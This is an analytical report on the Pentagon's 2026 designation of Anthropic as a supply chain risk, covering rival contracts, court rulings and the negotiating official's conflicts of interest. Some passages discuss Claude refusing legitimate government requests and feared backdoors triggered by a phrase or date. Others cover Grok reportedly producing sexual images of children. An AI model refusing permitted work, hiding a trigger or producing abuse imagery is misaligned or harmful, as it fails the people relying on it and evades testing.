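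Michael's latest description of the changeover is narrower than the October statement. According to Freedom Bunker, when CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not exclude other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely.

Meanwhile, Anthropic came to need the Pentagon less. Its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, up from $14 billion in February, according to Harris and Cho. A contract worth at most about $100 million a year fell from 0.7% of that revenue to 0.2%, so the contract alone gave the company very little reason to drop a limit it cared about. The designation may still have cost Anthropic a lot of business, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

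### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes", the permission that Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI says it still has three red lines, which forbid using the system for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract wording that OpenAI published in February and amended on 2 March is more conditional than those red lines.

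| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Do OpenAI's terms go beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Hardly, since the Pentagon's own policy helps decide when the ban applies |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought commercially | Probably, for bought data |
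| High-stakes automated decisions | Not one of its two final limits | None where the same rules require a human to approve | Hardly |
| Future changes in the law | The limits do not depend on the law | OpenAI says the laws and policies of early 2026 continue to apply | Yes, if OpenAI is right |
| Enforcement | By contract only, with no view of how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov | OpenAI runs its own safety software, has cleared staff involved and can end the contract after a breach | Yes, because OpenAI can check for itself |

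The weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires. The directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what is appropriate. She also wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. If policy allowed a weapon to select and attack targets by itself, the clause would not stop OpenAI's model from directing that weapon.

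OpenAI argues that the Pentagon can't escape the clause by changing its policy, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. A lawyer for the Pentagon could argue that "Department policy" there means the policy in force at the time.

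OpenAI also relies on keeping its model in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not provide for. That restriction would rule out a drone that has to work without a connection. The argument is less convincing for the kind of system Judge Katsas described, in which a model identifies a target and launches a weapon, because a model in a data centre could send the launch command over a network.

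OpenAI got considerably more on surveillance. The February wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information under existing law, which added little. After public criticism, the two sides agreed to a ban on deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans that expressly covers personal data bought from commercial sources. Amodei had worried about this kind of data because the government can often buy it legally.

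The amended clause still covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not apply when an agency gathers information about Americans while pursuing someone else. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but the two published clauses do not contain that promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled explanations had only raised more questions.

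In July, OpenAI described all three red lines as flat prohibitions in its contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The February weapons clause is not that absolute, though the contracts may have changed by July.

### Could Anthropic have had the same deal?

Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws on military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. He argued that specific bans were unnecessary because law and policy already ruled those uses out, and said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

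OpenAI's February wording resembles that offer because it mostly cites existing rules. The ban on using bought data differs from the offer, since Amodei says the Pentagon had wanted to delete similar language from Anthropic's draft a few days earlier. If the Pentagon was willing to give Anthropic the new wording too, that might explain why Michael thought on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

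OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. But it is uncertain whether the Pentagon offered Anthropic equal terms. In July, Warren was still asking whether any of the eight companies had received narrower wording than Anthropic had been offered.

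### Who could stop a forbidden use?

OpenAI accepted looser wording on weapons but kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It has "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software around the model that checks how people use it, and can run and update filters that look for forbidden uses. It also sends engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and says its safety researchers remain involved. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, block a request or alter the model once it was deployed.

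OpenAI's control of its filter is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had feared that a guardrail would block a request during a fight, and Hegseth had said that his other vendors would never have a veto. The filter could block a request in the same way, and OpenAI could change it during a war.

The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has no right to block a lawful request because it agreed to all lawful purposes. The unpublished parts of the contract may also restrict how OpenAI uses its filters. But Michael was also worried about refusals that nobody intended, which a promise not to interfere can't prevent. The Pentagon would need to test OpenAI's filters on combat tasks just as it would need to test Claude.

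### xAI and Google

Much less is public about the terms for xAI and Google. The May announcement gives one standard for all eight companies, "lawful operational use", and mentions no exceptions. Two months later Warren wrote that the department had provided no details of the contracts beyond that standard. She asked whether the wording was the same for all eight companies and how xAI's February agreement differed from the later ones.

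The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted OpenAI's terms. That's possible, because Michael wanted identical terms for everyone. But much of OpenAI's protection comes from its control over how its model is run, and another supplier could sign the same clauses without keeping such control. If xAI or Google delivered a model under the announced standard alone, it would have no contractual grounds to object to a lawful use that Anthropic had refused.

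### Did the replacements face the same checks?

The new suppliers went through ordinary security checks. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. Claude had received the same level of approval in 2025. These approvals mainly concern whether a system protects the data people put into it, so they don't show whether a model will refuse an order or give bad military advice.

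The Pentagon's specific fears about Anthropic would need a different investigation. In March Michael said a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed the military, made things up on purpose or ignored instructions. A developer at any AI company could try this. The Pentagon also told the D.C. Circuit that it was working with counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies to assess whether Anthropic's products contained exploits, including any planted by foreign nationals. OpenAI, Google and xAI also hire internationally, so a fair comparison would put their models through the same assessment.

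It is not clear that officials did so. Warren asked for the criteria used to choose Reflection and for the tests the Pentagon uses to compare different companies' models on a given task. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there had been "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

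The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found wider weaknesses in October. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps train staff on the guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February.

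The findings make it harder to assume that every replacement received the scrutiny that Michael demanded for Anthropic in his memorandum. However, the auditors examined only ten projects, some at an early stage, and were not comparing suppliers.

### The model that officials still wanted

Officials wanted Anthropic's Mythos model even while the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In April Anthropic limited the preview version to about 50 partners because the model could exploit software flaws as well as find them. That month Trump said Anthropic was shaping up and a deal with the Pentagon was "possible", according to a CNBC report that TechNet and other associations cited. One source told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

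Michael said in May that the government as a whole was handling Mythos separately because the model could find and patch vulnerabilities. In August Judge Lin wrote in the Northern District of California order that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". She thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. An official might answer that a model this good at breaking into software was too important to ignore, whoever had made it.

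The Pentagon can have good alternatives to Anthropic for one task and poor ones for another. Gemini or ChatGPT could summarise reports, but an agency that needed to find flaws only Mythos could find had no substitute. Such a capability should give the supplier leverage until rivals match it, which in AI may take only a few months.

Anthropic could use that leverage in the dispute over its weapons and surveillance limits only by tying access to Mythos to the outcome, for example by withholding it until the Pentagon lifted the designation. That would have left government networks more exposed and looked very much like the veto Hegseth had accused the company of seeking.

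A powerful model can also give the government a new way to pressure its maker. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. The company shut off both models for all customers until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had done what the government asked. The next day, Michael posted that it was still a designated supply chain risk, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Lutnick cannot lift the Pentagon's designation, so unless a court strikes it down, his trust helps Anthropic only if he persuades Hegseth or the President.

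## What did the courts make of the Pentagon's risk finding?

Two federal courts reached opposite results in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Judge Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation on 27 August, but two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September.

The courts differed mostly because the two statutes are worded differently. But they also disagreed about free speech and the right to a hearing, which the Constitution protects whichever statute the government uses.

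| Question | Judge Lin, on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes, because the risk has to come from "an adversary" | No, because it can come from "any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, since it had openly refused a contract term | Yes, since it trains Claude not to do certain things |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
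| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to reply? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, soon afterwards |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation stays |

### The spring orders

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the judge decides the case. It blocked the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's order to federal agencies. Lin found no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary, as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported.

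On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. But the court agreed to expedite the case and heard arguments on 19 May.

From April to September, each side had part of what it wanted. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and defence contractors could deal with Anthropic in their other business. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its own systems and contracts.

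### From shutdown to tampered updates

Much of the California case was about what Anthropic could do to Claude once the Pentagon had it. Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that the company might disable the model, or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also feared that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which he called "drift", and that a new version might contain hidden biases or a back door.

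Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, responded in a sworn declaration that the company cannot access a model once it is deployed, and that the model cannot drift because it stays fixed. The government offered no evidence against this.

In the Northern District of California order, Lin traced how the Pentagon changed its argument. In a declaration dated 17 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. In later briefs, government lawyers called the threat "model poisoning" and told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

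Officials may drop a bad argument and still rely on a good one. But the main danger cited in the memorandum was a shutdown in combat, and the Pentagon could have learned that this was impossible by asking Anthropic before the designation.

The worry about updates is harder to dismiss. Every update is a whole new model, so a tampered one would have to pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone installed it. It could pass, because a developer might train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, and testers who never tried that phrase or date would miss the tampering.

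But the government gave Lin no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. It had also audited the Claude models already in use and did not report any tampering.

The government dropped the shutdown argument in Washington too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority upheld the designation anyway, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority considered training itself a way of manipulating Claude, so Anthropic's lack of access after delivery mattered much less.

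### Requests that Claude refused

The Pentagon's best evidence was that Claude had refused some government requests. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

In the California case, the government relied on the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found this unpersuasive because nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought the model's limits were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

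The same incident can support both rulings. It gives no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage a customer, which was the issue under Section 3252, but it shows that training can make Claude refuse a legitimate request from an official. The majority considered such refusals relevant whatever their cause.

Katsas's opinion for the D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic has also blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Katsas concluded that the company was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail in a defence system.

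The evidence for "able" is strong, but "willing" is less certain, because Anthropic helped to solve the problem of the health agency's refusals, and Lin recorded as undisputed that the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were purely contractual. The majority also relied on an Anthropic employee's question about the Maduro raid, which it thought had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin gave that question little weight because Amodei had cleared it up before the designation.

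Still, a military can't be expected to wait for a model to refuse in combat before acting. Katsas said at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are good reasons to be careful with any frontier model, but they don't explain why the Pentagon should replace Claude with ChatGPT.

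### What "manipulate" covers

Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as hacking or hiding malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its limits openly and refused to sign. She wrote that a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

The Washington judges did not dispute her view that Section 3252 requires bad intent, or that Anthropic had none, according to *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua. But they held that Section 4713 is different. The Vanguard USA reported that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes them as interpreting "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating it. According to RedState's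 *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called this a "certainty" in Claude's case, not merely a risk, although he accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

Henderson thought the majority had read the word too broadly. In her view, Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product, MeriTalk reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

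The majority's textual argument is fair, because judges usually assume that a change in wording, such as the one from "an adversary" to "any person", is deliberate. The definition also covers actions that "deny" the use of a product, which describes a refusal quite well.

This definition includes too many companies. Every developer of a frontier model trains it to refuse some requests, and OpenAI also runs a filter that can block what Pentagon staff ask for. If all of that is manipulation, the definition can't separate a risky AI supplier from a safe one. The Secretary would have to make that distinction when he decides whether exclusion is necessary and whether a milder measure would work, and the majority largely left it to him to balance such risks.

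CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic goes further and argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That is probably an exaggeration, because the statute concerns information technology and the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to build its restrictions into the product. A company that refuses a contract term but can't change how its product works would be harder to designate, though very few software companies are in that position.

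### Punished for refusing, or for speaking?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, but the Pentagon may decline to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Anthropic had both refused the any-lawful-use term and criticised it in public, so each court had to decide whether the refusal or the criticism had led to the designation.

Lin applied a two-stage test. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly.

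For the first stage, Lin could quote the officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures also came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

At the second stage, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk without any publicity. But they had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin treated this as a concession that the Pentagon would have found the company a risk even if it had signed, so the refusal to sign could not be the real reason for the finding.

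In February, however, Hegseth had said that Anthropic could avoid designation by accepting the term. He issued this ultimatum two days before Amodei's statement and carried out the threat on the date he had set. That sequence supports the D.C. Circuit majority's finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin's answer is that Anthropic had been speaking publicly about these dangers for weeks before the ultimatum, and that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute was in the news.

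The refusal explains the Pentagon's wish to stop using Claude much better than it explains the other measures. Agencies with no military role had to drop the product, and Hegseth told contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic, though neither step would make a weapon more reliable. Lin was reviewing those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 exclusion, so both courts could be partly right about motive.

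As a customer, the government can react to a contractor's speech in ways that would be illegal if it were regulating the public. Lin also thought it had lost that freedom here, because officials were making a public example of Anthropic to deter other companies. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

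In *supply chain risk*, their coverage on the technology blog Techdirt, Gellis and Masnick welcomed Lin's ruling as a defence of free speech and due process. The America First Policy Institute agreed with her that "national security" must not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to what the military needs from a critical supplier. It argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. This is a strong argument for ending the contract but a weaker one for the risk designation, since Anthropic had offered to leave and help with the handover.

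### The missing hearing and the milder measures

Lin held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to reply before the government labelled it a security risk and took away its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's 18 August decision about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The appeals court had required the government to give notice and a chance to reply before such a listing, unless it could show a particular need for urgency.

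Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon told it promptly about the exclusion and then let it contest the reasons. Anthropic argues in its petition that this ruling conflicts with the circuit's precedents. The Pentagon can cite the war with Iran as a reason for haste, which it could not do when it listed Hesai. Lin saw no emergency, since the deployed models could not change and the Pentagon could decline to install new ones.

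The courts also disagreed about whether the skipped steps mattered. According to Lin, an agency's procedural error is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more. The majority was satisfied that a hearing would not have affected his decision. That approach could reward an official for making up his mind early, because the more firmly he commits himself in public, the easier it is to argue that a hearing would have been pointless.

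Lin found that the wrong official had assessed the risk, and that Hegseth's papers addressed milder measures only in a standard sentence stating that none was reasonably available. The Pentagon could have used its ordinary buying powers to remove Claude, with Anthropic's help. Government lawyers replied that this would leave Claude in subcontractors' products, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned that problem. Procurement rules also already restrict some subcontracts with excluded companies. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Hegseth's finding.

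Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The only earlier document supporting the designation was a vendor's background report, dated two days after the ultimatum, which contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later described.

### Where the cases stand

Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction. The government had asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused because the Pentagon had misapplied the law, in addition to skipping required steps.

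Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies, including NASA, on one claim because they had taken only interim steps.

The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one, so the government would need to file a new appeal to challenge the August decision. In October the National Law Review alert reported no further action in the California case.

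On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. The ruling was, however, the first by an appellate court on whether an American company's safety limits can make it a security risk.

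Two days later, when the court had not yet announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare.

### What the rulings do to the bargaining

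Neither court stopped the Pentagon from turning to other AI suppliers. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor, and her orders never required it to use Claude. So the pressure from rival suppliers, which grew over the summer as their models became ready, would have been much the same if Anthropic had won both cases.

The rulings differ on what the Pentagon can threaten beyond ending the contract. Under Lin's approach, the Pentagon can still end the contract, as a private customer could, but it can't designate a supplier a security risk just for refusing a term and publicly explaining why. In the earlier invented example, Supplier A would lose its sale to the buyer but not the further 50 points it would lose from a designation.

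Under the majority's approach, a supplier's refusal can itself be part of the risk if the supplier can train its limits into the model. A Secretary who threatens designation now has a good chance of winning in court, so suppliers have more reason to believe the threat and less to gain from holding out until a judge intervenes.

The Washington ruling probably matters more to a supplier in a future negotiation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once". Section 4713 is broader than the older Section 3252, so a Secretary has little reason to use Section 3252 against an American company. Challenges to Section 4713 exclusions also go to the D.C. Circuit, which is not bound by a California trial judge's view of the First Amendment.

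Both rulings give officials a reason to be more careful about what they write. Hegseth's insults and Michael's complaints about the press were among Anthropic's best evidence. Another Secretary could make the same threat in private, cite only the contract term the supplier refused, and say nothing about the supplier's attitude. That would be easier to defend in court, although the supplier would be under just as much pressure to sign.

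Even a complete victory on rehearing would not restore Anthropic's original position, because the Pentagon has already moved its work to other models and no court is likely to order it to move back. The main benefit to Anthropic would be that contractors could use Claude in defence work again. The next supplier to refuse a contract term would also have less to fear.

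## Can the official who negotiates the contract judge the risk impartially?

The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic was mostly a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the company's contract at the time. Under the department's procurement regulation, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin counted this among the errors that made the Section 3252 designation unlawful. Contractors, other agencies and Congress also have to decide how far to trust a risk finding by an official who wanted something from the supplier.

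### From a negotiation to a threat

Michael wrote that Anthropic had begun as a manageable business problem and become an unacceptable threat during the talks. In the passage that Lin quotes in the Northern District of California order, he gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms of service that limited the department more than the law does.
2. It claimed a role in approving operational decisions. (Anthropic denies this.)
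3. In the last weeks of the talks, it used them for its own publicity and became hostile in the press.
4. Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the existing contract allowed that use.

All four are things that Anthropic said or asked for. Michael also listed technical dangers, such as back doors and hidden biases. But between December and March his opinion of the company had changed, while a back door had become no easier to build, so the technical dangers can't explain why the risk went up.

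The official's opinion could still be relevant evidence. At the July hearing in California, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it but can't do that with a frontier model. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without telling anyone, so the department has to trust the developer to be open about it. Parloff's live account of the hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), also records Harlow's argument that a company's public statements can be evidence of its intentions. A negotiator who has watched a company under pressure for months may know more about its intentions than an analyst reading a file.

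But a company defending its commercial interests would also refuse terms, explain itself to journalists and ask how a customer was using its product. This conduct made Michael's work harder, and he might have read it differently if he had not needed Anthropic to sign.

### The department's answer

The department justifies his double role by citing expertise. Michael stated in a court declaration that his office "has assumed responsibility" for supply chain risk assessments relating to AI, after reorganisations in 2025 and because of its knowledge of the subject. Expertise is a sensible reason to involve him, since few officials understand how developers train a model, and the intelligence under secretary might have had to ask Michael's staff anyway.

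Lin noted that Michael did not claim the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that anyone had changed the regulation. The paperwork also obscured Michael's role in the decision. The two officials who recommended the designation wrote that they had relied on a risk analysis from the chief information officer, but the one they attached was Michael's.

The memorandum got the technology wrong, which weakens the expertise argument. Government lawyers later dropped its main warning, about interference during an operation, and turned instead to the danger of tampering with a new version. That danger is partly a counterintelligence question, on which the intelligence under secretary has at least as good a claim to expertise as Michael.

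### What the impartiality rules cover

The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required officials to do business "with complete impartiality and with preferential treatment for none". It has also required contracting officers to treat contractors fairly and impartially. These broad duties don't settle who should assess a supplier. The regulation has been more specific about private companies. A company that the government hires to evaluate bids may not judge its own products, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity.

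Government officials must also follow ethics rules, which mainly concern personal interests. Michael set out how he would comply in a March 2025 letter published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025). A criminal statute bars him from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect his own finances, or those of his wife and minor children, unless he has a waiver or an exemption applies. Under the defence authorisation act for 2022, he must also stay out of matters involving any organisation he worked for or helped to run in the previous two years, unless the department authorises him to take part.

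These rules would cover an official who owned shares in the supplier or had just left its board. They are much less useful when an official's only interest is in winning the negotiation, because the government employs him to do that.

### What might push the official

Lazarus (2026) described Michael in *Fortune* as the Pentagon's most aggressive public fighter in the dispute and reported that he called himself "one of the best deal guys". A negotiator gains leverage if the supplier knows that he can also find it to be a risk. Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's email of 4 March are strong evidence that the risk finding and the deal were linked, but they don't prove that Michael wrote anything he didn't believe.

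Michael said in March that he wanted every AI company on the same terms, and Hegseth had already ordered officials to put the clause in every AI contract. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Uniform terms are a legitimate aim for a buyer, but they give Michael a reason to treat a refusal as serious even when the use the supplier forbids hardly matters to the military.

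Michael finished the memorandum on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Government lawyers argued that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process starts. They cited a Supreme Court case about immigration policy, but in that case the agency took six weeks to reconsider. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, might explain the hurry, but it also gave the Pentagon a reason to keep using Claude, which it did for months.

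The best-documented pressure on Michael came from positions that had already been announced. By the time he finished the memorandum, the President had told every agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth had called his own decision final. If Michael had concluded that more testing would be enough, he would have contradicted both of them in wartime. He had also publicly attacked Amodei.

The government's lawyers wrote that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". In July Harlow told Lin that if she sent the designation back for correction, the department would probably fix the procedural faults and reach the same decision. The Pentagon was predicting the result of an assessment it had not yet redone, though the evidence may have been strong enough to justify that prediction.

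Once an official is negotiating or has an arrangement for a job with a company, the criminal conflict-of-interest law treats the company's financial interests as the official's own. Michael pledged to resign from about 30 companies and investment firms on taking office, so he might well return to the technology industry. No public evidence shows that he was seeking work with one of Anthropic's rivals, and an official who wanted a later job in the industry would also have a reason not to offend Anthropic.

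**Financial interests.** According to official forms, Michael agreed to sell his shares in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle within 90 days of his confirmation. Google and the other three companies were among the eight suppliers that signed classified agreements in May 2026. The Office of Government Ethics lists five certificates of divestiture issued to him in 2025, which let an official postpone tax on assets he has to sell. The list doesn't name the assets or prove that he sold them.

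He could keep his shares in Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips, if he stayed out of matters affecting them. He made a similar promise about Perplexity, an AI search company where he had held a position.

His letter did not mention xAI, but the general ban would apply to any shares he knew he owned. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, citing his ethics filings, reported that he sold a stake in xAI on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million. He held the stake through an entity called KQ Partners and still owned it when the Pentagon announced a deal with xAI. There is no clear record of how he acquired the stake or who bought it. The Pentagon says he complied with the ethics rules.

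In March, Jacobin carried *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026), a report by the news outlet The Lever based on financial disclosures. The Lever reported that Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic, and argued that he might have a financial incentive to steer contracts to certain AI firms. If the competitor was xAI, he had sold the stake more than seven weeks before he wrote the memorandum, but he would still have owned it in September 2025, when the Pentagon first demanded permission for all lawful uses, if he had bought it by then.

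The filings are a good reason to ask what part Michael played in the Pentagon's dealings with xAI before January, but they don't show that money influenced the memorandum. An official who owns shares in one of Anthropic's rivals also doesn't necessarily benefit when Anthropic is harmed. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of it, so an official with shares in Alphabet or Amazon would lose something too.

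### When the official needs the supplier

An official can also be too lenient. If his department depends on a supplier, as the Pentagon did on Anthropic in early 2026, he has a reason not to look hard for problems. If he found one, he would have to either give up a tool that troops were using or sign a document admitting the risk.

The Pentagon's reliance on Claude doesn't seem to be why it first accepted Anthropic, since it put the company through a long security examination. But if Michael's fears in March were justified, someone should have raised them while the department was building its systems around Claude.

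The Pentagon also had a reason to approve Anthropic's possible replacements quickly, because Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere was more convincing if another model had access to classified systems. News of xAI's agreement came out the day before he delivered his ultimatum.

In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren published her objections to xAI's classified access (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She cited reports that the Pentagon had ignored concerns about Grok from the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration, and warned that a leak from the model could reveal military plans.

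Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth also cited researchers' estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and the Pentagon may have dealt with the agencies' concerns before it granted access. But the comparison with Anthropic is uncomfortable, because the Pentagon excluded that company partly over concern that its model might refuse too much, yet admitted Grok's developer even though Grok had apparently refused too little.

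### How much should a finding change your mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why it matters who makes the finding. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of suppliers are dangerous. A neutral assessor flags 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a flagged supplier is dangerous is then:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 = 47%

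Now suppose the assessor is also trying to get a better deal, and flags 90% of the dangerous suppliers and 60% of the safe ones. He catches more of the dangerous ones, but the chance that a flagged supplier is dangerous falls to 14% because he also flags so many safe ones. A third assessor depends on the suppliers and flags only 20% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. The table shows the results if each assesses the same 1,000 suppliers.

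| Assessor (invented numbers) | Dangerous suppliers flagged, out of 100 | Safe suppliers flagged, out of 900 | Chance that a flagged supplier is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged supplier is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Wants a better deal | 90 | 540 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Depends on the suppliers | 20 | 18 | 53% | 8.3% |

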